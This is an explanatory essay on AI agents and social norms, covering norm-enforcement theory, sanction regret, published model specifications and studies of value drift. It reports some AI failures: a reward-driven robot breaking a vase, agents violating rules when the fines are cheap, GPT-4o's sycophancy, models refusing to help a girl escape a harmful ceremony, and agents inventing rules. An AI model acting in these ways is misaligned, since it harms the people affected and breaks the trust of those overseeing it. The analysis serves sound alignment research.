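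*r* ≥ (1 − *δ*)[(1 − *θ*)*V* − *P*] / (*δθV*)

Suppose a delivery is worth 100 and costs 70, the chance of a bad one is 10%, and the weight is 0.9. Without deterrence, the chef earns an average of 20 a week, so a one-week boycott costs her 20. Deterrence would save her 10*r* in each later week, and together those weeks count nine times as much as one week now. She gains if 90*r* is at least 20, so *r* must be at least 0.22. People may therefore help to enforce rules that they mostly disagree with. But if she thinks there is only an even chance that the other restaurant will join in, the threshold doubles to 0.44.

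She has a reason to boycott even when the fishmonger cheated only the other restaurant. If she keeps buying, everyone concludes that the rules no longer suit her and stops expecting joint boycotts. The fishmonger can then cheat her too.

### What the institution must be like

Hadfield and Weingast derive the qualities the institution needs from the chef's decision. Its rulings must be public and clear, because a chef who is unsure how the other chef will read them can't count on a joint boycott. Somebody must have the authority to settle doubtful cases, as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland. The rules must also be stable, because the chef gives up profit now for protection later.

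Nobody can list every future dispute, so the rules must be general enough for the chef to predict how they apply to something like a new kind of packaging. The judge must also be neutral, because if rulings depend on whom the judge likes, the chef can't predict them from the rules. Finally, the institution must hear evidence and arguments from the people involved, because the chef may be the only one who knows why a late delivery ruined her evening.

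Fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya offers some support. Hadfield and her collaborators asked people whether they would help enforce a ruling by the elders, for example that a thief must pay three goats for stealing one. In her AI2050 interview, Hadfield reports that people were clearly less willing if the elders had failed to announce the meeting in all the villages, as their procedure requires. The cases were imagined and the team was still analysing the data, but the answers suggest that people care how an institution reaches its decisions.

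The model gives less reason to expect fair rules. The institution must satisfy everyone whose help it needs, which discourages privileges for a few. But if the fishmonger also sells to a small food stall whose boycott would make no difference, the institution can ignore the stall's complaints and keep order just as well. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge in a footnote that the rules need only protect those essential to enforcement.

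### Gaps in the instructions

Such institutions matter for AI because nobody can tell a machine everything it should do. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to an employment contract. Economists have long recognised that people can rarely write a complete contract, which would specify what the worker should do in every possible circumstance. They fail to foresee some circumstances, and a court couldn't verify others. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Designers of reward functions face much the same obstacles, so better engineering can narrow the gaps but not close them.

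Rewarding whatever is measurable can make matters worse. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. A self-driving car rewarded strongly for speed may likewise neglect courtesy to other drivers, which is much harder to score.

In their main example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker paid per box would walk around it. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and she expects to pay for the vase, lose future work or feel ashamed if she breaks it. These terms also protect her, since she needn't finish the job if her employer locks her out.

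Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the machine to be able to predict what the community would punish, rather than have designers respond by adding a rule about vases. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about a broken vase. But the vase might be sacred to the patients, who might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The community's norms have gaps too, because general rules can't settle every case in advance, so people turn to courts or other classification institutions.

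The argument establishes that a machine needs information from outside its instructions, but it gives weaker support for the claim that the machine needs to forecast sanctions. The vase examples differ mostly in their facts, such as what the boxes contain and what the patients believe. A robot trained to care about people's health and respect what they hold sacred could learn those facts and reach the same answers. The two designs would produce different answers mainly when a community punishes something harmless or tolerates something harmful.

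### Competence without compliance

Hadfield has developed these ideas into a research programme with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They expect AI agents to run businesses, hire people and advise governments. In their view, democracy depends on the norms people follow in these everyday dealings, such as a firm paying what it owes after losing in court. Agents that ignored these norms could weaken democracy without anyone intending it.

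The programme distinguishes normative competence from normative compliance. A competent agent predicts what the community will classify as wrong and how likely the community is to punish it, then uses those predictions in pursuing its owner's goals. A compliant agent follows the community's classifications even when it could get away with a violation. Suppose a shop could save $100 by breaking a labelling rule, and inspectors catch one violation in ten and impose a $500 fine. The expected fine is $50, so an agent that was competent but not compliant would break the rule.

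Both properties have formal definitions. The agent starts out uncertain about the local norms and updates its beliefs as it observes people's reactions. It is *ε*-competent if it earns at most *ε* less than an agent that knew the norms from the start, averaged across the communities it might enter. When the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be punished, even the best learner will earn less than the agent that already knew the rule.

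The measure of compliance is "sanction regret". It can be written as

SR(*π*) = E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | *π*] − E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | *π**]

Here C is 1 if the community classifies the action as punishable and 0 if it doesn't, *π* is the agent's behaviour, and *π** is the behaviour of a community in equilibrium. If γ is 0.9 and nobody in equilibrium breaks the labelling rule, an agent that breaks it every week has a regret of 10, even if the inspectors never catch it.

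The inspiration is Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imaginary fair-minded observer through whose eyes people judge their own conduct. Smith thought a moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, whether or not anyone blames them. Sanction regret captures part of this idea because it also counts violations that nobody notices.

### Choosing a supplier

The programme's main example is an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. Its instructions mention only price, quality and reliability, and there are too many suppliers for people to check every choice. It then encounters situations like these:

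| Situation | Variations |
|---|---|
| An elected official urges the retailer to drop a supplier | The supplier opposed the official's re-election, allegedly treated workers unfairly, or insulted a wealthy resident |
| A long-standing supplier is linked to unpaid taxes | People accuse it on social media, a lower court finds it guilty, or it has only expressed support for not paying |
| A supplier wants the retailer to pay a small-claims judgment before the next delivery | The supplier can't afford to lose the retailer, or the retailer can't afford to lose the supplier |
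| A new supplier's salesperson sends hostile emails | They attack a racial group or a political party |
| A supplier with a record of late deliveries wants a new contract | It offers a lower price, a false report to a regulator about the retailer's competitor, or cryptocurrency for the agent |

Some of these cases are easy. A lower price is ordinary bargaining, and a well-trained model should refuse a bribe without needing guidance from a local institution. The unpaid judgment shows why compliance matters. If the supplier can't afford to lose the retailer, an agent that considered only the likely penalty might advise the retailer not to pay.

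The emails are harder because democratic communities could reasonably disagree about them. One community might want firms to avoid a supplier whose staff attack a racial group, but not one whose staff criticise a political party. Another might consider all such opinions irrelevant to business, and a third might expect civility towards everyone.

An institution could help the agent handle the official's request. A retailers' association, for example, might publish a specification that commits its members' agents to resist political pressure. That general wording would be enough to stop the agent from dropping a supplier because the supplier opposed the official's re-election. For the labour allegation, the agent would also need to know whether a court had confirmed it, which it could look up through a public service.

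The insult is the most ambiguous case. Dropping the supplier might uphold civility, or it might give a rich person special treatment. The agent could put the question to a human jury, or use a model that predicts the jury's verdict, as long as real juries keep deciding cases to check the model against.

### Institutions that agents could consult

The programme calls a body of this kind a Model Specification Institution. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write and update its specification. The institution would also produce training examples, a reward model and an online service to answer agents' questions as they work. The public would set the selection procedure, as it does for juries, and AI companies wouldn't choose the participants.

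Existing systems could help communities enforce their norms on AI agents. Certificate authorities, which verify the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent meets certain standards of behaviour and revoke the certificate if it stops doing so. Current certificates can't show this, because they are issued without examining how a program behaves. Reputation networks like those of online marketplaces could record an agent's conduct over time. Hash registries, which store digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, could be adapted to other material, such as lessons that parents and teachers have approved for AI tutors.

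Punishing an agent also requires identifying it and knowing who is responsible for it. In *AI safety and governance*, Hadfield proposes identifying and registering agents so that ordinary rules about contracts and unsafe behaviour can apply to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a register that links each agent to a legally responsible person and to the documents that define its authority.

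Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, also proposes regulatory markets, in which private companies would develop and provide regulatory services. Another proposal is a register of the most advanced AI models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computing power and data they had used, where the data came from, how they had tested the model, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register.

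Business customers would have to check that a model was registered or face penalties, just as employers must check that a worker is allowed to work. This spreads enforcement among ordinary firms, as in the fishmonger model, although here the state punishes firms that don't check. The government could also quickly stop the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. But the register is meant to give the government information, and it wouldn't specify which norms a model should follow.

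### What happens to the three kinds of norm?

Hadfield and Weingast's theory divides behaviour into punishable and not punishable, and has no separate categories for conventions, social norms and moral rules. It can still distinguish them by who classifies the behaviour and who enforces the classification. At the robot waiter's dinner, custom sets both the side to serve from and the rule of silence during a toast, but only the rule of silence depends much on the guests' disapproval. The rule about peanut sauce has many more enforcers, including the waiter's employer and the courts.

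This suggests a practical version of Turiel's question about authority, namely which institution can change the rule. A host, for example, can change the rules about table manners but not the rule against injuring people.

The translation is incomplete because moral rules in Turiel's sense hold regardless of what any authority allows, whereas a rule in this theory holds only as long as some institution upholds it. Under this theory, as under the theory of appropriateness, a machine has no grounds to object when a whole community approves of cruelty.

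### When the community is wrong

Suppose the shops in a town refuse to buy from a despised minority and boycott any shop that does. A competent agent foresees the boycott and drops a supplier who belongs to the minority. A compliant agent drops her even if nobody would find out it had kept her. The compliant agent's sanction regret is zero, because the formula counts only what the town considers wrong.

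Smith's distinction between being blamed and deserving blame should help here, but the formula captures only part of it. It covers acts that a community would punish if it knew about them, but not acts that deserve blame even though the community approves of them, such as dropping this supplier. The programme's imaginary spectator judges by the community's standards, so he would approve of dropping her too, whereas a spectator who was impartial between her and her neighbours presumably wouldn't.

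In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, Patel (2025) asked Hadfield whether the approach commits a naturalistic fallacy by inferring how AI should behave from how human societies work. Hadfield answered that she takes a "purely positive standpoint": she describes what sustains social order without claiming that the order is good. She also described morality as a classification scheme that people coordinate on. For a society to be stable, she said, "It doesn't really matter what the correct answer is", but most people have to consider the answer fair. Her position is consistent, but a designer still has to decide which social orders a machine should help sustain.

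A defender could add that the programme is meant for democracies, whose institutions recognise everyone's equal worth and let people change the rules. National law might forbid the town's boycott, in which case the agent should follow the law. That is a good answer where the law is just, but democracies have enforced racial segregation by law. Equal worth is also part of the programme's definition of democracy and doesn't follow from the model, in which a minority too weak to affect enforcement can be ignored.

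The best argument for deference is that the alternative concentrates power. If millions of agents overrule communities whenever their trained values conflict with local norms, a few companies will have taken over decisions that belong to the public. This is a serious objection to agents that campaign against local norms, but a weaker one to an agent that just keeps buying from the boycotted supplier. The programme also allows human dissent. Under it, agents should explain to their owners the consequences of following or breaking a norm, and distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake. A shopkeeper who wanted to defy the boycott could therefore tell the agent to do so.

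### When communities disagree

In the model, everyone knows which institution to consult, but real people belong to families, firms, religions and countries, each with its own rules. Sometimes a higher institution settles who decides what. The United States Constitution, for example, lets religious groups shun members for dressing immodestly but does not let them physically abuse children.

International trade often has no such arbiter. Suppose a supplier has campaigned for transgender rights. Customers in one country boycott retailers that buy from her, and customers in another boycott retailers that drop her. Even if a retailer's AI agent predicted both reactions perfectly, those predictions wouldn't determine which norm it should follow. If it only minimised the retailer's losses, it would follow the norm of the richer market.

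Disagreement also weakens enforcement. With the numbers used for the restaurants, if a chef thinks the chance that the other chef will join her is below 22%, boycotting is never worthwhile, even if the institution's standards all match hers. Voluntary institutions, such as the retailers' association, don't force one answer on everyone, but they also let firms choose the most lenient specification. An agent that finds two institutions in conflict should at least tell its owner, because choosing between them is a value judgment, not a prediction.

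### Machines that punish people

The programme also proposes that agents take part in third-party punishment, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that ignores court orders. If they don't, offenders will have less to fear as agents replace people in business. A similar problem appeared in the silly-rules simulations, where groups fell apart when members found too few punishers.

But machines could punish too effectively. In the fishmonger model, a violation leads to a one-week boycott by two restaurants. If 10,000 purchasing agents relied on the same online service, an innocent supplier could lose nearly all its customers within minutes because of one mistaken entry. Human boycotts are slower, and some buyers ignore them, which gives an accused supplier time to respond.

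Machines may also apply rules more strictly than people do. In an experiment Hadfield described to AI2050, one group judged whether an outfit had short sleeves, and another judged whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. People were generally less likely to say that an outfit broke the rule than to say that it had short sleeves. An agent that described each outfit accurately and then applied the rule literally would therefore punish more people than the community would. It might also punish people for breaking rules that don't exist, since the strongest model Li and colleagues tested invented many such rules.

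Hadfield and Weingast's requirements suggest some safeguards. An agent should punish only on the basis of a published ruling, and the accused should have a chance to present evidence. The penalty should end after a fixed time, as the restaurants' boycott did. Refusing to trade has an advantage over a rebuke because it doesn't require people to accept a machine as a moral critic. But it can do far more damage, so an agent should get its owner's approval before any refusal that threatens someone's livelihood.

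### The case for training values in

A commitment to fair treatment, fixed in training, would give an agent a reason to keep the minority supplier whatever the town thought. Developers could also test for that commitment before releasing the agent, whereas they can't test how an agent will behave under norms that don't exist yet.

Hadfield's main target is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. She objects that a constitution makes sense only as part of a process in which courts interpret it and the public can change it. She also cites Google's Gemini, which drew German soldiers of 1943 who weren't all white men, and blames developers' assumption that they could simply put values into a model. The example shows that a model can misapply a good value when it misjudges the context, but not that the model should have taken its values from whatever people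 punish.

Two other proposals set narrower targets. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI assistant should meet the standards appropriate to an assistant rather than align with "human normativity writ large." A purchasing agent would then follow the ethics of a good purchaser. Those surely rule out bribes, but someone would still have to decide whether a good purchaser cares about a salesperson's politics. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Law is more public than custom and has courts to interpret it, but it also has gaps and can be unjust.

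Even an agent that follows its community's norms depends on training, because developers must train it to comply and decide which community and institutions it should recognise. In the town with the boycott, an agent trained to follow local shopkeepers would drop the supplier, while one trained to put national anti-discrimination law first would keep her.

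## How should an AI assistant combine local conventions with commitments that hold everywhere?

Developers who train one assistant for users in nearly every country have to decide which norms it will keep everywhere and which it will take from the people it talks with. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026, describes how its GPT models should behave. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI sorts its rules by who may set them aside, which is close to Turiel's question about authority.

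### Who can change which rule

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version groups its principles under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Each principle has one of five levels of authority. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes these levels in detail.

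| Level | Who can set the rule aside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in the conversation | Cooperate when authorised people want to correct or stop the model |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The company that builds the application | Its own instruction to argue one side of a political question |
| User | The user, by asking explicitly | Answer questions from an objective point of view |
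| Guideline | The user or developer, even by implication | Don't swear, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

The political and pirate examples come from an earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level to avoid paternalism.

In a separate list of red lines, OpenAI commits never to let its models facilitate severe harms such as terrorism, child abuse, persecution or mass surveillance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these red lines unchanged from the previous version. Under the red lines, local adaptation in OpenAI's own consumer products should never override any principle above the Guideline level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI only encourages other companies that build on its models to observe this limit, so a firm selling a wedding-planning app in one country could adapt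 it further, though it still couldn't override a Root rule.

The 2026 version gives local norms a clearer place than before. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care now includes following relevant social and professional norms by default. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, including a section called "Love humanity", so that tone and format adapt to what people prefer. Mowshowitz fairly objects that loving humanity isn't a style. When a company removes its own style rules to accommodate other people's preferences, it can remove a value along with them.

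The rule about side effects has moved from the Root level to the User level, which creates a different problem. As 日本時事新聞 explains, GPT needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people more than social norms accept. But where the custom itself is harmful, the harm doesn't exceed what people accept, so the rule doesn't require permission. If everyone in a town thinks it normal for apprentices to suffer burns, one more burn is within the norm. The permission also seems to come from the user rather than the person harmed. The rules against serious harm still apply, so the gap matters mainly for smaller injuries.

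Anthropic relies more on judgement. Fortune (2026) reports that the new constitution contains hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, notes in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many other parts set out broad principles instead of clear rules. These principles come with ranked priorities, examples, and a distinction between strong and weak duties. Small matters of format belong in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Lawfare quotes one that tells Claude Opus 4.5 to avoid bullet points and bold type if the person asks it to. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document.

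Both companies always forbid a short list of severe harms and let users choose the format. For the wide area in between, OpenAI specifies who may change each rule, while Anthropic gives Claude considerations to weigh. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Weighing considerations helps Claude adapt when a user brings up a custom that no developer foresaw, but it makes Claude's answers harder to predict. OpenAI's Spec isn't much more predictable in hard cases, though. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases.

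### Knowing the local manners

An assistant can't follow local norms without knowing them. *NormAd* (2024) tests this knowledge with about 2,600 descriptions of social situations from 75 countries. In each one, the model judges whether somebody's behaviour is socially acceptable there. The prompts differ in how specific they are about the culture's norms. Models struggled at every level of detail, particularly when the prompt gave only a country or a general value.

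Varying how much a model is told about local norms helps locate the cause of a mistake. A model that makes a mistake when told only the country may not know the local rule, and better data or a question to the user would help. If it still makes the mistake when given the rule, the problem is applying it, and more facts about the country won't help.

The benchmark is a limited guide to today's assistants. The models tested are from 2024. All the questions are in English, so the results don't show whether a model knows Korean manners better when it reads Korean. Each country has about 35 situations on average, so a country's score of 60% would have a margin of error of around 16 percentage points. The newer studies of everyday norms suggest that the weakness has lessened, though models still underestimate how much judgments vary between societies.

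A perfect score on *NormAd* also wouldn't show that an assistant handles customs well, because the right answer is always whatever people in that country accept. That standard suits etiquette, but an assistant that went along with every custom would score as well as one that refused to go along with harmful ones. A fuller benchmark would add customs that hurt someone and test whether the assistant can tell if people there accept each one and whether it would help with it.

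### Moralising and going along

An assistant can fail by treating one culture's manners as morality. OpenAI illustrates this with a user who asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. The bad answer calls it a tribal council that modern courts should probably replace. The good answer explains that it is a council of elders that settles disputes, and that people value it where formal courts are hard to reach. It also mentions that some jirga rulings have been criticized for conflicting with human rights standards, and lets the user weigh that criticism.

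OpenAI invented that exchange, but Gemini made a real mistake with a similar cause when it drew racially diverse German soldiers. It applied a present-day expectation of diversity in pictures to an army that had enforced racial exclusion.

The opposite failure is to accept a harmful practice because it is a local custom. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *SpecEval* (2025), which studies whether models follow their developers' published specifications, cites this as an example of the significant gaps that remain. The episode wasn't about customs, but a model that readily agrees with its users will presumably also agree with a parent who says that a child's injury is part of a tradition.

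A model can also support a harmful custom by refusing to help someone escape it. Models in Pattison's study mostly refused the kind of request a girl makes when she asks how to get out of a ceremony that will hurt her.

Training against one failure can easily worsen the other. If a developer penalises every critical remark about foreign customs, the model will lecture less about jirgas but also object less to cruelty. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tried to avoid this by treating two kinds of question differently. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. This distinction is hard to apply because most harmful customs fall somewhere between euthanasia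 and genocide, and the model has to decide which treatment they get.

### One ceremony in two countries

Suppose two families in different countries each ask an assistant to help plan a coming-of-age ceremony for their 13-year-old daughter. In both ceremonies, an elder blesses the girl, the guests share a meal, and she receives a new name. The second family mentions that an aunt will also cut three lines into the girl's cheek, leaving scars.

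| Part of the answer | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Blessing, then meal | Meal, then blessing |
| Gifts | Money in a plain envelope | Cloth, never money |
| Speeches | Anyone may speak; first names are fine | The oldest guest speaks first; use titles |
| Law and services | That country's laws and clinics | That country's laws and clinics |
| Cutting the cheek | The same answer, if it came up | No help with the cutting; explain the injury and suggest a substitute |

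The first three rows should vary, and the assistant should base them more on the family than on its general picture of the country. Under OpenAI's new rules on context, GPT should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). If the second family wants the blessing first, it should come first, whatever their neighbours do.

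The same distinction protects families from suspicion. If a family from the second country asks about a ceremony without mentioning any cutting, where they live gives the assistant no reason to bring it up. If they mention "the marks" and the meaning is unclear, the assistant should ask. The experiments on robots' clarification questions suggest asking "Will anyone cut her skin?" rather than "Which cheek?", because the second question implies that the assistant is willing to help.

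The answer about the cutting shouldn't vary. The cut injures someone other than the person asking, the scars are permanent, and a 13-year-old whose whole family expects her to agree can't freely consent. None of this depends on the country or on what the neighbours think. The assistant can vary how it puts the answer. With the second family, it can acknowledge that the marks show which lineage the girl belongs to, and ask whether painted lines would carry the same meaning. The grandparents may object that paint is no substitute, and the assistant can help the parents prepare for that conversation, but it still shouldn't help with the cut.

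If the parents say they will go ahead anyway, advice on a cleaner way to cut might prevent an infection, but it would also make the assistant a participant. It seems better to explain the signs of infection and where to get medical care, since that protects the girl without helping anyone injure her.

The girl might ask for help herself. OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17 call for involving a trusted adult in situations that affect their safety. The adults closest to her are planning the cut, so the assistant should help her think of someone who isn't involved, such as a teacher or a doctor. It also has to keep what she says out of the invitations. Cornelißen describes a similar example from the Spec, in which a woman tells GPT she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, which must not reveal the pregnancy.

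If the daughter were 25 and wanted the marks, the assistant could treat them much like a tattoo, explaining the risks and how to find a competent practitioner. The custom would be the same, but she would have chosen the injury herself.

Harder cases include practices familiar to the developers. Many American parents have a baby's ears pierced, and many families, for religious or other reasons, have a newborn son circumcised. Both practices cut a child who can't consent. The piercing is minor and the hole may close. Circumcision is permanent, and people disagree about whether its medical benefits and religious importance justify doing it before the boy can choose. The tests of harm, reversibility and consent don't settle that disagreement, but they do show that an assistant needs a better reason than familiarity if it refuses to discuss the cheek marks but willingly helps plan a circumcision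 party. Developers could check for this bias by swapping the countries in a test question while keeping the injury the same.

### When norms move after training

The second family's customs may change. In ten years, most families there might paint the lines, and an assistant that still relied on the old customs would give outdated advice. It might even slow the change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modeled mathematically how this could happen when everybody has a personal AI assistant.

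The model represents a person's values as a list of numbers, *V*. The assistant keeps an estimate of those values, *M*. A third list, *E*, stands for the values that would serve the person best under present conditions. Some of the numbers concern the whole society and others only a local group. *E* drifts slowly and occasionally jumps, for instance when a new technology changes how people depend on one another. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate:

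*M*(*t*+1) = (1 − *λ*)*M*(*t*) + *λV*(*t*)

Here *λ* is how fast the assistant learns. The person's values change too:

*V*(*t*+1) = *V*(*t*) + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) + influence of neighbours + random exploration

The weight *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength". It combines how closely the assistant sticks to its picture of the user with how much it influences the user. Because that picture is an average of the user's past values, a strongly aligned assistant pulls the user back towards them.

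Some evidence supports the assumption that assistants influence people. Tomašev and colleagues cite Salvi and colleagues, who found that GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. They also cite Costello and colleagues, who found that short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

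A simple case shows what the equations imply. Suppose everyone in a group has the same values, nobody explores at random, and *E* moves at a constant speed *v*. Eventually *V* and *M* move at that speed too, but they trail behind. The assistant's estimate lags the user by *v*/*λ*, and the user lags conditions by

*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)

If, for illustration, *v* is 0.001, *w* is 0.05 and *λ* is 0.01, the user lags by 0.02 with no influence from the assistant. With an alignment strength of 0.1, the lag is 0.22, eleven times as much. After a sudden jump in conditions, someone whose values fitted the earlier conditions would close nine-tenths of the gap in 45 steps without the assistant, but would need about 600 with it.

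The user may never notice. In the model, people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it matches their values, and the probability of using it is exp(−*γd*²), where *d* is the distance between *V* and *M*. In the example that distance is 0.1, so if *γ* is 1, the user still consults the assistant 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant agree with each other while both drift away from the world around them.

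They conclude from their analysis and simulations that a fixed alignment strength risks "value lock-in", in which people and groups keep values that no longer suit their circumstances. They favour assistants that adapt over time, accommodate different values and can reason about them. They also examine when strong influence between neighbours can erase the differences between subcultures.

Another remedy is to let the assistant learn faster. In the formula, raising *λ* to 0.1 cuts the lag from 0.22 to 0.04. But an assistant that instantly adopts whatever its user now believes is close to a sycophant, so fast learning is more suitable for table manners than for the rule against injuring people.

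The model offers less guidance on rules against injury than its division into global and local values might suggest. Its global values are those that everyone shares at a given time, and they drift just as local values do. The model also measures how well off people are by how well their values fit their surroundings, so if a society turns to persecution and *E* moves with it, those who refuse to go along score worse. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this, disclaim any ethical prescription, and note that resistance is sometimes morally necessary.

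The Friedkin-Johnsen model of how opinions spread, an older model that they build on, could represent such resistance. In it, each person keeps a fixed pull towards their initial opinion, however much their neighbours change theirs. A designer could give an assistant a fixed anchor like this for the few values that concern injuring people, and let it learn quickly about everything else. If society became crueller, the anchor would usefully slow the assistant's adoption of the new norms. But if the designers had overlooked a cruelty that people later came to reject, the anchor would also slow the assistant in rejecting it. Even the fixed commitments therefore need some way to change, and somebody has to be in charge of changing them.

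### Who writes the universal part?

At present, AI developers decide which commitments hold everywhere, and they can change them. OpenAI has published eight versions of the Model Spec since May 2024. In August 2026 its rule about side effects was at the Root level, where no user could override it, but OpenAI had moved it to the User level by the end of October. A rule at the top of the Spec is thus unconditional only for the people in the conversation, because OpenAI can reclassify it.

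The case for leaving this to developers is that they can act now. They can see how a model fails across many countries at once, test a commitment before release, and correct a bad one within weeks. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders compare them with what the models do, although OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. But developers have interests of their own. Shany points out that Anthropic's constitution generally gives the company's interests precedence over those of users and other operators. OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of the 2025 version of its Spec. A company that wants to sell in a country also has some reason to find that country's customs acceptable.

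Law has more legitimacy in a democracy because elected representatives make it, courts interpret it and anyone can look it up. An assistant therefore has a better justification when it tells the second family that cutting a child is a crime in their country than when it cites company policy. But laws apply only within their jurisdictions, and some permit or require cruelty, so national law can't supply commitments meant to hold everywhere. OpenAI's limit on local adaptation makes an exception for legal compliance, so a statute can change rules that a custom can't. The company promises to be open with users of its consumer products about significant changes of this sort, especially where they could affect human rights. This would help people notice a bad law's influence, but it wouldn't protect the girl from being cut.

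Others would give the public a larger say, because people have to live with these systems and because a wider group would notice assumptions that developers don't know they hold. A panel that included families from the second country would soon ask about circumcision. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Lawfare suggests that Claude's constitution invites more review from users and the public than system prompts do. But inviting comment still leaves the decision with the company. If the public did decide, a majority could vote to remove a minority's protections. Citizens' assemblies, which hear evidence and arguments before they vote, reduce that danger but don't remove it.

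Human rights standards are the remaining candidate. Fortune reports that Anthropic's 2023 constitution took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration is attractive because it protects individuals from those with power over them, and because no AI company wrote it. The United Nations adopted it in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. Critics reply that much of Africa and Asia was then under colonial rule and had no vote. They could also argue that its articles are too general to settle a dispute about a ceremony, since they prohibit cruel treatment but also guarantee the right to take part in the cultural life of one's community.

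Later treaties answer much of this. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, including the states that were colonies in 1948. The convention obliges governments to work towards abolishing "traditional practices prejudicial to the health of children". That covers the cheek cutting fairly directly, and it gives the assistant a reason that doesn't come from a company in California or from the girl's aunt.

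Human rights treaties, then, look like the best starting point for the commitments that hold everywhere. They bind governments, not assistants, so developers would still have to turn them into instructions and decide what counts as prejudicial to health. Public panels would be most useful for those decisions. A panel with members from many countries could consider ear piercing, circumcision and cheek marks together and publish its reasons. Developers could then train and test their models on its answers.
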